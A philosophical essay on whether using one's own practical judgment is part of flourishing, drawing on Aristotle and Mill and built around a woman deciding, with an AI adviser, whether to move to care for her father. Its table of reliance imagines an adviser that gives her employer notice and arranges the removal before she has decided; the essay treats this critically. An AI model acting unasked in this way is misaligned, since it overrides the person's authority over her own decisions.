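# Exercising one's own practical judgment as part of a flourishing life

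## What is claimed about judgment and the good life

Practical judgment is deciding what to do in a particular situation, including which ends matter there. A person exercises it in choosing a career, answering an awkward letter, or settling how much of a weekend to give to a sick relative. Few people doubt that it is useful, but some philosophers also hold that exercising it is itself part of flourishing. "Flourishing" is a common translation of the Greek *eudaimonia*, which means living and doing well over a life, as distinct from feeling good at a time. If these philosophers are right, a person who hands her decisions to a wiser adviser gives up part of flourishing even if every decision turns out better. Aristotle and John Stuart Mill supply the best-known arguments for this view. The opposing view is that a sensible person lets the better judge decide.

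The disagreement is less hypothetical now that software gives personal advice. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems to support human flourishing, raises the question of what should happen when a system's assessment of someone's long-term flourishing conflicts with that person's preferences.

### The case

A 41-year-old woman must decide whether to leave her job and move to another city to care for her father. She likes the work and has friends where she lives. Her father has not asked her to come. Her AI adviser can predict better than she can how going or staying would affect her father's health, her income, her chances of finding similar work afterwards, and how satisfied she will be with her choice in five years. It recommends the move.

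The case assumes only that the adviser is better at prediction. Deciding whether the woman's later satisfaction should outweigh what she owes her father or what she has put into her career also takes practical judgment. The adviser might be better at that too, but the case doesn't guarantee it.

Whether she has a moral duty to go is a separate question from whether going, or deciding for herself whether to go, is good for *her*. Philosophers call what is good for a person prudential value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good, but that leaves open whether giving it is good for the giver.

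### Three claims about deciding for oneself

Someone who tells the woman "it would be good for you to work this out yourself" could mean any of three things.

The *results claim* is that using her own judgment will lead to a better outcome. People often have good reason to believe this, since they know their own circumstances and tastes better than most advisers do. The case is designed to remove much of that advantage.

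The *growth claim* is that using her judgment will develop or preserve her ability to judge. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2011) says in *Creating Capabilities* that people typically acquire trained abilities of every sort by exercising them, and may lose them if they have no opportunity to do so. A tool can improve results without producing growth. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, a paper on using AI to augment human thinking, give the example of a calculator, which helps people get the right answer to a hard multiplication without making them better at arithmetic. They also discuss the fear that people who regularly hand moral and prudential reasoning to AI advisers will weaken their own capacity for it. Mill's argument that the faculties develop only through choosing is at least partly a growth claim.

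The *constitutive claim* is that exercising her own judgment is part of a person's flourishing, whatever else it produces. A pianist who wants to perform a sonata has to book a hall and play the notes. Booking the hall only helps bring the performance about, so she loses nothing if someone lends her one. Playing the notes is part of performing the sonata. If she plays a flawless recording through loudspeakers instead, the audience may hear something better than she could have managed, but she still has not performed. Defenders of the constitutive claim think that deciding how to live is part of living well in roughly the way that playing the notes is part of performing.

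The distinction is old. Translators usually render a phrase of Aristotle's as "means", though "things toward the end" is closer. The essay *Means and Ends* reports that several modern scholars take such things to include components of the end as well as instruments for reaching it. One activity can be both, as when playing the notes is part of tonight's performance and also practice for the next one. A person can therefore consistently accept all three claims about judgment, or any one of them alone.

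Different evidence bears on each claim. A study that compares outcomes can count against the results claim, and a study that follows people's abilities over some years can count against the growth claim. Neither study could refute the constitutive claim by itself, because that claim is about what a good life consists in, not what judgment will bring about. Its defenders therefore need a different kind of argument.

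The constitutive claim is about *exercising* judgment, not just having the capacity for it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on what people stand to lose to AI, describes autonomy both as a capacity to determine the course of one's own life and as actually making one's own decisions. The woman could have the capacity without using it. Nussbaum illustrates the difference with an example from the economist Amartya Sen: a person who is fasting and a person who is starving are in the same nutritional state, but only the one who is fasting could eat. A woman who freely lets the adviser decide resembles the person who is fasting. In her own political theory, Nussbaum argues that governments should secure the opportunity and leave its use to the individual. Someone could accept all of that and still deny that a person who never uses the opportunity is worse off for it.

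### Advice, deference and degrees of reliance

Deliberation is weighing considerations to reach a decision. Advice is a recommendation, with or without reasons, that the recipient may weigh. Deference is adopting another person's verdict because they gave it, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. A person can deliberate carefully about whom to trust and then defer on the question itself. If the woman checks the adviser's record, finds it excellent and moves because of the recommendation, she has used her judgment about the adviser but deferred on whether to move.

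"Relying on an adviser" therefore covers a wide range of conduct. The five degrees below are a working classification and do not come from the literature.

| Degree of reliance | What it looks like in the case |
|---|---|
| 1. Taking information | The adviser supplies forecasts of her father's health, her income and her later satisfaction. She works out what her options are and what the forecasts count for. |
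| 2. Taking options with reasons | The adviser sets out courses she had not considered, such as six months' leave or bringing her father to live near her, with points for and against each. She compares them and chooses. |
| 3. Weighing a recommendation | The adviser recommends the move and gives its grounds. She tests them against her own view of the matter and may reject them. |
| 4. Adopting it unweighed | The adviser recommends the move. She moves because that was the recommendation. |
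| 5. Letting the adviser act unasked | She has given the adviser standing permission to manage her affairs. It sends her employer notice and arranges the removal before she has raised the question. |

Deference begins at the fourth degree, but she hands over some of the work of deciding well before that. Finding the options is often the harder part of a decision, and at the second degree the adviser does much of it. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in extended reality, describes an adviser at roughly this degree. The adviser offers "day in the life" walkthroughs of possible futures and side-by-side traces of their consequences, marks the uncertainty, and leaves the choice to the user. The framework describes this role as externalising the deliberation itself. That seems accurate, and it is a reason to be wary of saying that the second degree leaves her judgment untouched.

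The scale classifies what the person does, so the software's output alone does not determine her place on it. The same recommendation, with the same reasons, puts her at the third degree if she thinks it through and at the fourth if she does not. Erler and Müller describe someone who systematically defers to an AI adviser on weighty moral choices and can justify them only by repeating the device's rationale. That person is at the fourth degree, even though she can recite reasons. They also discuss devices that only alert a user to a state, such as tiredness, that might impair her moral reasoning, and these belong at the first degree. Another device they discuss, a "Socratic" adviser proposed by Lara and Deckers, prompts the user to think harder without giving her a ready-made answer. It has no obvious place on the scale, since it adds to her deliberation without taking over any of it.

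How much the degree matters may depend on the subject. Erler and Müller imagine a man, Theodore, who wants a decent return on his retirement savings but does not want to learn how to invest. He delegates most of the decisions to a trusted financial adviser, human or artificial. Erler and Müller see nothing to criticise in this. They are more critical of someone who systematically defers on moral questions, and say he has arguably failed to develop an important aspect of himself as a person. Like Theodore's, the woman's decision is partly about her own interests, but it resembles the moral cases in how serious it is.

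### What theories of wellbeing imply

Whether the constitutive claim can be true depends partly on what wellbeing is. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so for them judgment matters only because of how it feels and what it leads to. On their view, a woman who is just as content after deferring has lost nothing. Desire theorists hold that wellbeing is getting what one wants, so deciding is good for her if she wants to decide. Only seeming to decide would not be enough, because that is not what she wanted. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people beyond the pleasure or satisfied desire they bring. Living one's own life reflectively may or may not be on the list; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing cites James Griffin and Connie Rosati in connection with the view that it is. The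 entry treats eudaimonist accounts as a version of the objective-list theory. On Aristotle's account, the human good consists in exercising reason well, which makes the constitutive claim nearly true by definition. But because the account requires reasoning well, it is unclear what a person gains by judging badly.

### Three readings of "no outcome can replace it"

People who accept the constitutive claim tend to add that no outcome, however good, could replace a person's own judgment. This can mean at least three things, and what the woman would have to do depends greatly on which one is meant.

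On the *distinctness* reading, nothing else is good in the same way. If the woman defers and her life goes better, the improvement consists of other goods, and this one is still missing. Nussbaum makes a similar claim about the ten central capabilities that she thinks every citizen is entitled to, which include practical reason. She argues that a nation cannot make up for a lack of one by supplying more of another. The parallel is limited, because her subject is what governments owe people. Distinctness still allows trade-offs. Nussbaum's own example is Eteocles, in Aeschylus' *Seven against Thebes*, who must kill his brother or see the city destroyed. She thinks that one option is clearly worse, but that choosing the other is still a horrible wrong. The woman has much less at stake, but she too might be right to defer and might still lose something by it.

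The *necessity* reading is that a life cannot flourish unless the person exercises their own judgment. Nussbaum comes close to this when she writes that people who are well nourished but have no power to plan for their own health and nutrition "are being taken care of the way we take care of infants". This reading claims more than that judgment is part of a flourishing life, since a part may not be necessary, as when a pianist leaves out a trill and has still performed. Because it applies to whole lives, it permits a person to hand over a particular decision provided that they do not hand over too many, and anyone who holds it needs to explain how many is too many. It also allows that a life which falls short of flourishing could be better for the person than one full of independent judgment and constant pain.

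The *priority* reading is that no gain elsewhere outweighs the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two such relations distinguished by Griffin. One good "trumps" another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. In one form of the weaker relation, "discontinuity", *enough* of the first good outranks any amount of the second. The philosopher Simon Knutsson cites W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure.

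Discontinuity requires only a limit on how much value comfort can add. Suppose that *x* years of comfort are worth 8*x*/(*x* + 1) on some scale. One year is then worth 4, three years are worth 6, and each extra year adds something, but the total never reaches 8. If a lifetime of deciding for oneself is worth 9 on the same scale, no amount of comfort can match it. A single decision is worth perhaps a tenth of a point, which a little comfort easily outweighs. So under discontinuity the woman could reasonably trade away this one choice, but not all of her choices. Trumping would rule out even the single trade, whatever she stood to gain.

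Both relations allow a common scale, as the example shows. Many philosophers reserve the word "incommensurable" for two options that are not equally good even though neither is better. Joseph Raz tests for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose the woman could decide for herself, with somewhat worse results, or have the adviser decide, with better ones, and neither life seems better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, adding an extra week's holiday a year to the second life would make it better. If the holiday seems not to make it better, the two were not equal. Some philosophers attribute such cases to vagueness in the word "better". If the options really are incommensurable, neither the better results nor the loss of her own judgment outweighs the other, and comparing the two lives does not settle which she should choose.

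## Aristotle on deliberating for oneself and heeding good counsel

Aristotle's ethics, from the fourth century BC, gives the classic defence of the claim that exercising one's own practical judgment is part of a flourishing life. Yet Aristotle also bluntly tells people to listen to those who are wiser. He even raises an objection to his own view, that anyone who obeys the wise has no need to be wise.

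In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a person of practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as someone who deliberates well about what is good for himself, not only for his health or strength but for living well in general. This requires knowing particulars as well as principles. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to improve anyone's health than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome. People learn particulars from experience, so Aristotle doubts that the young can have practical wisdom.

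### From the human function to deliberation

Aristotle makes his argument in pieces, spread over several books of the *Ethics*. In order, the steps are roughly these:

1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. The human function is activity of the soul that involves reason.
3. So the human good, which is flourishing, is rational activity done well over a complete life. This completes the "function argument" of Book 1, chapter 7.
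4. Having a good mind or character is not enough for flourishing. A person has to use it, as he adds in chapter 8.
5. To act virtuously, a person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character. These conditions come from Book 2, chapter 4.
6. To choose something is to desire it as a result of deliberation, according to Book 3, and Book 6 adds that a choice will not be right without practical wisdom.
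7. So a flourishing life includes deliberating well and acting on the result.

Aristotle reaches step 2 by elimination. He thinks it would be odd if carpenters, tanners, eyes, hands and feet all had functions but a human being had none. He rules out growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share, and that leaves a life of reason. *Notes on Nicomachean Ethics I.7*, a set of university course notes, points out that he puts all this conditionally: *if* the human function is rational activity, then the human good is doing it well. He had reason to be cautious, because a carpenter's function depends on other people wanting tables, and it is not obvious that human beings serve a comparable purpose. Some activities that only humans do, such as forging banknotes, are also not good.

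In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, a white paper applying Aristotle's ethics to artificial intelligence, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) answer the objection that he derives an "ought" from biology. They argue that his idea of human nature includes judgments of value from the start. This saves the argument from a fallacy but makes it less ambitious, because it offers no independent proof that reasoning is central to a good human life.

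Being a good specimen is also different from having a good life. A lyre-player who plays well is a good lyre-player, but playing well may not be good *for him*. Aristotle partly addresses this by saying that people who love justice take pleasure in just acts, as people who love horses take pleasure in horses. His answer helps explain why deciding is good for people who enjoy it, but it applies less well to the woman with the AI adviser if she finds the whole decision miserable.

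Aristotle supports step 4 by comparing life to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to someone who competes, not to the strongest or best-looking person present. Nobody would say that a man who had every virtue but slept all his life was flourishing. A woman who could decide well but never does is in a similar position. Aristotle illustrates step 5 with grammar. A person can produce a correct sentence by chance or "at the suggestion of another", but he is a grammarian only if the correctness comes from his own knowledge of grammar. Aristotle thinks virtue demands even more. A pot can be good whatever its maker was thinking, but a just act is not *done justly* unless the agent meets the conditions in step 5.

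It remains unclear whether obeying someone else's reason could count as rational activity. Aristotle says that something can involve reason either by obeying it or by having it and thinking. In one English translation of Book 1, he then prefers thinking to obeying, as the more authoritative. In W. D. Ross's translation, he says there only that he means life in the sense of activity, which does not rule out obedience. He is mostly thinking of a person's desires obeying that same person's reason. But he compares this to the way people obey their fathers, so he evidently does not find it strange to share in reason by listening to somebody else.

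### Where Aristotle recommends counsel

Early in the *Ethics*, Aristotle quotes lines by the poet Hesiod that rank men in three grades. The best man "knows all things himself", the second listens "when men counsel right", and the man who neither knows nor takes another's wisdom to heart is useless. The quotation comes as Aristotle explains who can profit from lectures on ethics. Students need a good upbringing because it gives them their starting points, and someone who is already clear *that* a thing is so does not yet need to know why.

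In Book 3 he observes that people ask others to help them deliberate on important questions because they do not trust themselves to decide alone. He seems to regard this as ordinary good sense. He even counts what a person's friends can do among the things that are possible for her, since the initiative is still hers. But asking for help does not mean handing over the decision. On his account, a person stops inquiring when she has traced the action back to herself and to the ruling part of herself, because that part chooses. The woman can ask a friend what caring for a parent is like, count on another to help with the move, and still make the choice herself.

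He also says there that people deliberate about how to achieve their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Read strictly, this would leave out the hardest part of the woman's decision, how much her father's care should count against her work. But *Means and Ends* reports scholars who take "how to achieve an end" to include working out what the end consists in. If they are right, she is also deliberating when she asks what living well would amount to in her circumstances.

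In Book 6, Aristotle says that good deliberation requires more than a good result. A clever but bad man can calculate correctly and get exactly what he wants, which is a great evil. A person can also reach the right act through a false premise, as the woman would if she moved because she wrongly believed that her father had asked her to. Someone who deliberates well gets the goal, the manner and the time right. This counts against some deference, but not obviously against all of it. Suppose the woman reasons that the adviser has an excellent record and recommends moving, so she should move. Her premises may all be true. If she is still not deliberating well, it must be because a recommendation is the wrong kind of reason for such a choice, which Aristotle has not shown here.

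Aristotle has a separate name, "understanding", for the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters. He says understanding only judges, whereas practical wisdom issues commands. This fits the third degree of reliance, weighing a recommendation, very closely. He also says that people should attend to the undemonstrated sayings of the old, the experienced and the practically wise "not less than to demonstrations", because "experience has given them an eye". So a verdict can carry weight even without its grounds. But attending to a saying is not the same as obeying it, and the advice suits a listener who treats the verdict as strong evidence at least as well as one who adopts it without weighing it.

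In Book 2, Aristotle says that no set of precepts covers particular cases, so agents themselves must consider what suits the occasion, as in medicine and navigation. This rules out living by a rulebook but leaves room for an adviser who knows the occasion well, though the passage may seem to exclude one. His examples suggest relying on such an adviser, since most passengers leave the navigation to the navigator.

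### The medicine objection

In chapter 12 of Book 6, Aristotle asks what practical wisdom is for. Good people don't seem to need it, since they will do good things anyway, and people who are not yet good could obey someone who has it. Everyone wants to be healthy, but few people study medicine to get there; they do what the doctor tells them. Aristotle asks why people couldn't live well in the same way. The woman could ask almost the same question about her AI adviser.

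Aristotle first answers that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the virtue of a part of the soul. The objector assumed that practical wisdom is worth having only for its results, and Aristotle is entitled to reject that assumption. But the objector can still ask why the virtue of a part of someone's soul should be good for that person, and to answer this Aristotle needs the function argument again. The reply also gives a reason to have practical wisdom but not to use it, since a person could have it and still let someone else decide. So the reply shows that the objection is incomplete but does not defeat it.

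He then says that wisdom does produce flourishing, but "as health produces health" rather than as medicine does. A doctor's skill makes someone else healthy, whereas health makes the person who has it healthy. If practical wisdom is like health, then obeying a wise adviser doesn't give a person the flourishing that wisdom produces, just as having a healthy doctor doesn't make a patient healthy. This is close to a pure statement of the constitutive claim, which defeats the objection if it is true.

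Aristotle's comparison with health has two difficulties. First, he spells it out only for philosophic wisdom, which is knowledge of the highest things, and not for practical wisdom. But his reason is that philosophic wisdom is part of virtue as a whole, and since practical wisdom is too, it seems fair to extend the comparison. The second difficulty is more serious. The objector thinks practical wisdom is like medicine and Aristotle thinks it is like health, so he cannot settle the dispute just by stating the comparison.

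Aristotle's distinction between making and acting gives some support for it. When people make something, they have an end beyond the making, but "good action itself is its end". A house is no worse because the builder followed someone else's plans. The woman's income and her father's blood pressure are results too, and she may as well use someone else's expertise to get them. This would also explain why Theodore, who delegates his retirement savings in Erler and Müller's example, seems to lose nothing. Looking after her father well, however, is an action, and the woman cannot have it done for her. The objector can reply that she could look after him patiently and kindly even if the adviser had made the decision to go, so Aristotle still has to show why the deciding matters as well as the care.

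Aristotle's next reply is that people achieve the human function only in accordance with practical wisdom together with moral virtue, because virtue makes them aim at the right target and practical wisdom enables them to reach it. But an obedient person also acts in accordance with practical wisdom, even though it is someone else's. Aristotle rules this out in the following chapter of Book 6, where he says that virtue is more than a state in accordance with right reason and implies the *presence* of right reason, which means the agent must have it. This makes his position clear, but someone who doubts it will see a definition here rather than an argument.

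He has more independent support for his last reply, which separates doing the right acts from acting rightly. Some people do what the laws require unwillingly, out of ignorance, or for an ulterior reason. They do everything that a good person would do but are not just, because they do not choose the acts for their own sake. Most people already believe something like this. If two sons visit their father every Sunday, one because the father is lonely and the other to stay in his will, hardly anyone would say that the sons are living equally well.

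How far this reply applies to the woman depends on why she moves. If she moves only because the adviser recommended it, she need not resemble anyone on Aristotle's list, since she acts willingly, isn't after an inheritance, and sincerely wants to do whatever is right. But she doesn't see why moving is right, and she would have stayed just as readily if the adviser had recommended staying, so it is doubtful that she is choosing the move for its own sake. The reply probably does apply to her, though less clearly than to the second son. If instead the adviser explains the grounds for the recommendation, and she sees their force and goes for her father's sake, the reply does not apply, because she is acting on a reason she grasps, even though someone else thought of it first. So Aristotle's best argument counts against adopting recommendations without weighing them and against letting the adviser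 act unasked, but not against weighing a recommendation.

Together, these replies show at most that a wise person has something an obedient person lacks. Very few people are wise in Aristotle's sense, since he thinks anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues. Half of the objection was about people who are not yet good, and his replies give them no reason to stop obeying, because he does not compare the obedient person with someone who decides for herself and decides badly.

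Aristotle also thinks that results matter. He says that flourishing needs friends, money and some luck, and that great misfortunes can "crush and maim" it, though they cannot make a truly good person miserable. His position is closest to the necessity reading of "no outcome can replace it", on which no amount of good fortune adds up to flourishing without virtuous activity.

### Whether Hesiod's second man can flourish

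Aristotle respects counsel but also demands that reason be present in the agent. These commitments are in tension in the case of Hesiod's second man, who does not know for himself but listens to good advice. This man can be read in two ways, which give different answers on whether he flourishes.

On a severe reading, someone who only follows good counsel does not live well, because the right reason that guides him is in his counsellor. The quotation gives this reading some support, since Aristotle directs the lines at someone who neither has the starting points of ethics nor can get them. If listening is the best such a person can do, he seems to fall short of living well. For someone who can still learn, such as a boy, listening may be a stage on the way to living well. Aristotle says that a boy is not yet happy, and that people who call him happy are congratulating him on his prospects.

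On a milder reading, the person who heeds good counsel can still flourish. Hesiod calls him good, and he does more than comply, since he has to recognise sound counsel and take it to heart, which requires what Aristotle calls understanding. Hardly anyone knows all things himself, and Aristotle observes that people ordinarily call in help on important questions, so if taking counsel ruled out flourishing, practically nobody would flourish.

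The choice of translation affects the case for the severe reading. If Aristotle already prefers thinking to obeying in the function argument, the foundations of his theory support that reading. On Ross's translation, it rests mainly on the later books. The milder reading seems right about a man who listens and comes to see the point of what he hears, and the severe one about a man who only ever does as he is told. Hesiod's line covers both men, and Aristotle does not separate them when he quotes it.

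### People said to lack authority over their own decisions

The ugliest part of Aristotle's theory is his view of people who spend their lives doing as they are told. In the *Politics*, he claims that a slave has no deliberative faculty, that a woman has one but it is "without authority", and that a child's is immature. He concludes that each has only as much virtue as their role requires. A man shows courage in commanding and a woman in obeying, while a slave needs just enough virtue not to fail in his duties through cowardice or lack of self-control. In the last book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle adds that a slave can enjoy bodily pleasures as much as the best of men, but that nobody assigns a slave a share in happiness.

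These passages show how literally Aristotle took the constitutive claim. He does not think a slave flourishes, however comfortable the slave is and however wise his master. The passages also show how the claim can suit people in power, because if some human beings cannot deliberate, ruling them deprives them of nothing they could have had. Aristotle had no good evidence that such people existed, and his own remarks give reason to doubt it. He admits that it seems absurd to deny slaves virtue, since they are men and share in reason. He also criticises those who would give slaves only commands, because he thinks slaves need admonition even more than children do. It would be odd to admonish someone who could not weigh what he heard.

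Scholars disagree about what "without authority" means. Nielsen (2015), in *The Constitution of the Soul*, objects that Robert Mayhew assumes the supposed defect must be cognitive and never considers that it may be executive. On an executive reading, Aristotle thinks a woman can reach the right judgment but expects her feelings to make her abandon it, so he thinks it dangerous to give women a seat in the Assembly or the courts. Trevor Saunders, whom Nielsen quotes, reads Aristotle more charitably and thinks the *Politics* treats a wife as nearly her husband's natural equal in deliberative power. Marguerite Deslauriers disputes the close connection Nielsen sees between Aristotle's psychology and his politics.

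None of these readings makes Aristotle right about women, but the phrase does describe a real predicament, in which a person can deliberate well and still not get to decide what happens to her. Athenian law and custom put many women in that position, whatever their nature. An adviser with standing permission to act unasked could do the same to the woman in the case by giving her employer notice while she was still deciding.

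A modern Aristotelian can drop Aristotle's false premises about who is able to deliberate. The theory then implies that slavery and the subjection of women, which Aristotle defended, are wrong because they stop people from deliberating for themselves, which is part of living well. This implication is a point in the theory's favour. But some people, such as those with advanced dementia, really can deliberate very little, and the theory implies that they cannot flourish, however contented and well cared for they are. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to treat exercising one's judgment as one good among several, not as the core of every good life.

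### Aristotle applied to AI

Ober and Tasioulas call Aristotle's views on slavery and women "grotesquely mistaken" but keep his general framework. They conclude that people should build and use AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help human beings exercise their capacities without systematically replacing human endeavour. They also warn that anyone who built machines with human-level reason and used them as tools would be repeating Aristotle's mistake about "slaves by nature".

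One of their arguments is that practical wisdom cannot be reduced to applying rules mechanically, which they say is what an algorithm involves. Whether or not that describes current systems, the argument concerns how *well* a machine can judge, so it gives the woman no reason to decide for herself if her adviser does judge better.

Their argument from the variety of goods is more useful to her. They hold that ethical questions often have a range of acceptable answers rather than a single correct one, because people can reasonably balance the same values in different ways. A panel choosing between job candidates might put loyalty above expertise or the reverse. People who choose differently within the range shape their own lives and characters. If moving and staying are both acceptable, better predictions will not settle which the woman should choose, and in choosing she partly determines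 what sort of person she will be. This gives her a reason to choose for herself even if she is not especially wise, which Aristotle's replies to the medicine objection could not do. However, the argument applies only where both options really are acceptable, and the adviser may be a better judge of that than she is.

Ober and Tasioulas also think that collective self-government has intrinsic value. They object to experts filtering citizens' political choices in advance because they think this infantilises people, and they think democratic decisions can be legitimate even when the outcome is probably not the best. Their argument does not directly extend to running one's own life, because it depends on citizens being free and equal members of a community who should govern themselves "without a boss". The woman's adviser is not her boss as long as she can ignore it or get rid of it.

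The white paper also proposes a qualified "right to a human decision" as a new human right. It would bar AI systems from making certain decisions, or let people opt out of them or appeal against them. This may be a good idea because it would protect people from what machines decide about them. But an official or a judge could satisfy the right by deciding on the person's behalf, whereas Aristotle's reply to the medicine objection requires the reasoning to be present in the person who acts.

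## Mill's argument that faculties develop only through choosing

Aristotle gives people a reason to become wise, but little reason to decide for themselves if they expect to decide badly. By contrast, John Stuart Mill argues in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone with "any tolerable amount of common-sense and experience" should plan their own life.

Mill argues mainly against custom and public opinion, not advisers. He thinks his contemporaries ask what people of their station usually do, and never what would suit them, until "they have no nature to follow". He concludes that people should be free to act on their own judgment, at their own risk, in matters that do not primarily concern others. But someone can object to social pressure and still welcome advice, so it isn't obvious how much of his case applies to the woman with the AI adviser.

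### Knowledge, growth and worth

Mill gives three different arguments, which he runs together.

Mill's argument from knowledge is that people usually know their own circumstances and character better than anyone else does. He accepts that customs are "presumptive evidence" of what other people have learned from experience. But those people may have seen too little or misread what they saw, and even a sound custom may not suit an unusual person. He compares a life to a pair of boots, which will not fit a man unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. This is a good objection to giving everyone the same advice, but it is weak against an adviser that knows the woman's finances, history and habits, since a bootmaker who measures carefully makes better boots than most customers could.

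Mill's argument from growth is that following even a good and suitable custom merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop a person's faculties. Perception, judgment, "discriminative feeling" and even moral preference are "exercised only in making a choice", and like muscles they improve only with use. Mill lists what choosing a plan of life requires: observation to see, reasoning and judgment to foresee, activity to gather materials, discrimination to decide, and firmness and self-control to stick to the decision. The woman loses some of this exercise even at the first degree of reliance, because the adviser does much of the gathering and foreseeing for her, though she still has to decide and stick to her decision.

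The argument from worth is closest to the constitutive claim. Mill admits that a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using any of these faculties. "But what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" he asks. He adds that what kind of people they are matters, as well as what they do.

Three of the chapter's best-known images belong to these last two arguments, though they do not all make the same point. Mill says that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty but "the ape-like one of imitation". If the woman followed her adviser, she would not be imitating anyone, since the recommendation might be quite unlike what other people do. But she too would need few of the faculties on Mill's list. The image also concerns a whole plan of life, so it does not show that taking a single recommendation is ape-like.

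Mill's comparison to a steam-engine comes from a passage about desires. He says a person has a character if his desires and impulses express his own nature as he has cultivated it, and someone whose desires are not his own has no more character than a steam-engine. The comparison doesn't apply to the woman if the adviser only works out how she can get what she already wants, but it becomes relevant if she gradually comes to want whatever the adviser recommends.

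Mill also imagines "automatons in human form" that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even existing, imperfect people for these machines. The example gives his argument little support, even though nearly everyone would agree with him. A hedonist would object to the exchange because the automatons feel nothing, and the thought experiment removes the people altogether when it needed to remove only their deliberation. The prayers are a better example. A machine that recites a prayer has not prayed on anybody's behalf, because praying is something the worshipper has to do. Mill needs to show that deciding how to live is also something people have to do themselves, unlike growing corn, which a machine can do for them.

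The chapter's most quoted sentence could belong to either the first argument or the third. Mill says that a sensible person's own way of laying out his existence is best, not because it is best in itself, but "because it is his own mode". He immediately compares this to finding boots that fit, which suggests he means that a person's own mode of life will suit him. Read literally, though, the sentence means that a mode of life is best simply because it is the person's own. That would support the constitutive claim, but it seems too strong, since people with ordinary common sense sometimes choose lives that make them wretched. It is easier to believe the weaker view that being one's own counts in a life's favour.

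### What Mill lets people take from others

Mill says that the young should learn the established results of human experience, and he calls it absurd to live "as if nothing whatever had been known in the world" before one was born. He thinks adults have the privilege of interpreting that experience for themselves and finding out which parts of it apply to them. He also accepts following a custom after thinking about it, which he says is better than following it blindly.

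Mill even allows that most people will follow someone else's lead. He says that new and wise things generally begin with one individual, and that the "honour and glory of the average man" is that he can respond to what is wise and noble and follow another person towards it "with his eyes open". The gifted person may claim only the freedom to point out the way. Aristotle's argument similarly allowed that someone can act well on a reason another person thought of first, provided she grasps it. The woman could therefore weigh her adviser's recommendation, see why it is right and follow it without falling short of anything Mill asks. If she follows it because the adviser is usually right, she knows the adviser's record but does not see the reasons for moving.

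Mill says that people's feelings and character become "inert and torpid" when they act from motives foreign to them, but he makes a further exception where affection or other people's rights are involved. So if she gives up work she likes because she loves her father, she does not damage herself in the way Mill fears. The exception covers yielding to her father's needs, but it doesn't obviously cover following a recommendation about them.

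Mill's other limits are less attractive. In the first chapter, he reasonably excludes people who still need others to take care of them, but he also excludes whole societies that he calls backward, and he accepts despotism over "barbarians" if it improves them. Like Aristotle in his remarks on slaves, Mill exempts the people to whom it would be inconvenient to apply his theory. His own argument from growth counts against this exemption, because if people develop judgment only by choosing, a despot cannot develop their judgment by choosing for them.

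### Whether a utilitarian can value choosing for itself

Mill was a utilitarian. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he holds that actions are right to the extent that they tend to promote happiness, which he defines as pleasure and the absence of pain. The arguments from knowledge and growth fit this view easily, because people who know their own circumstances and have practised judging will tend to make themselves and others happier. The argument from worth is harder to reconcile with it, because if the woman would be just as happy under guidance, it is unclear what a utilitarian could say she had lost.

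In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. He thinks that hardly anyone would agree to become an animal in return for all of an animal's pleasures, and that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. If choosing one's own life uses the higher faculties, perhaps the pleasures of a self-chosen life are higher too.

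Mill's doctrine of higher pleasures gives the woman a reason to use her mind, but not specifically to use it on her own life. She could exercise her higher faculties by reading history or arguing about politics while the adviser manages her affairs. The higher pleasures are also still pleasures, and she may get none from weeks of agonising over her father. Mill's test might supply the missing reason if people who had tried both deciding for themselves and relying on an adviser preferred to decide for themselves. But Mill asserts that people prefer the higher faculties in general and doesn't examine this comparison.

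Mill gives another answer in the first chapter of *On Liberty*, where he appeals to utility "in the largest sense", grounded in the permanent interests of "man as a progressive being". A progressive being has an interest in remaining able to improve, so a contented person who has lost that ability is worse off than she feels. But this answer mostly restates the argument from growth, since it protects her ability to develop. If she could keep that ability while leaving a particular decision to the adviser, her interests as a progressive being would be safe.

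At times Mill goes further and treats individuality as part of happiness. He calls it "one of the principal ingredients of human happiness" and complains that most people see no "intrinsic worth" in individual spontaneity. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he similarly says that people may first value virtue for its results and later desire it as part of their happiness. A utilitarian who thinks of happiness this way can hold a version of the constitutive claim. But deciding for oneself is then part of happiness only for people who want it for its own sake, which brings Mill close to the desire theory of wellbeing.

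The argument from worth probably owes more to Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar and statesman, than to utilitarianism. Mill takes the epigraph of *On Liberty* from Humboldt's *Sphere and Duties of Government*, on the "absolute and essential importance of human development in its richest diversity". In chapter 3 he quotes Humboldt's view that the end of man is "the highest and most harmonious development of his powers", which requires freedom and "a variety of situations". Humboldt treats development as the end, while a utilitarian would choose happiness. Mill wants both, and connects them by claiming that a person who develops his individuality becomes "more valuable to himself". But being a finer specimen is different from having a better life, as the example of Aristotle's lyre-player showed, and Mill does not prove that the first leads to the second.

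### How much choosing the muscle analogy requires

Mill says a person exercises his faculties "exactly in proportion" to how much of his conduct he decides for himself, which suggests that the more he chooses, the better. But more exercise isn't always better for muscles. A woman who runs three times a week can take the lift at the office without becoming unfit, and she would injure herself if she trained all day. If judgment is like a muscle, she can hand over some decisions without weakening her judgment, as long as she still makes enough of them herself.

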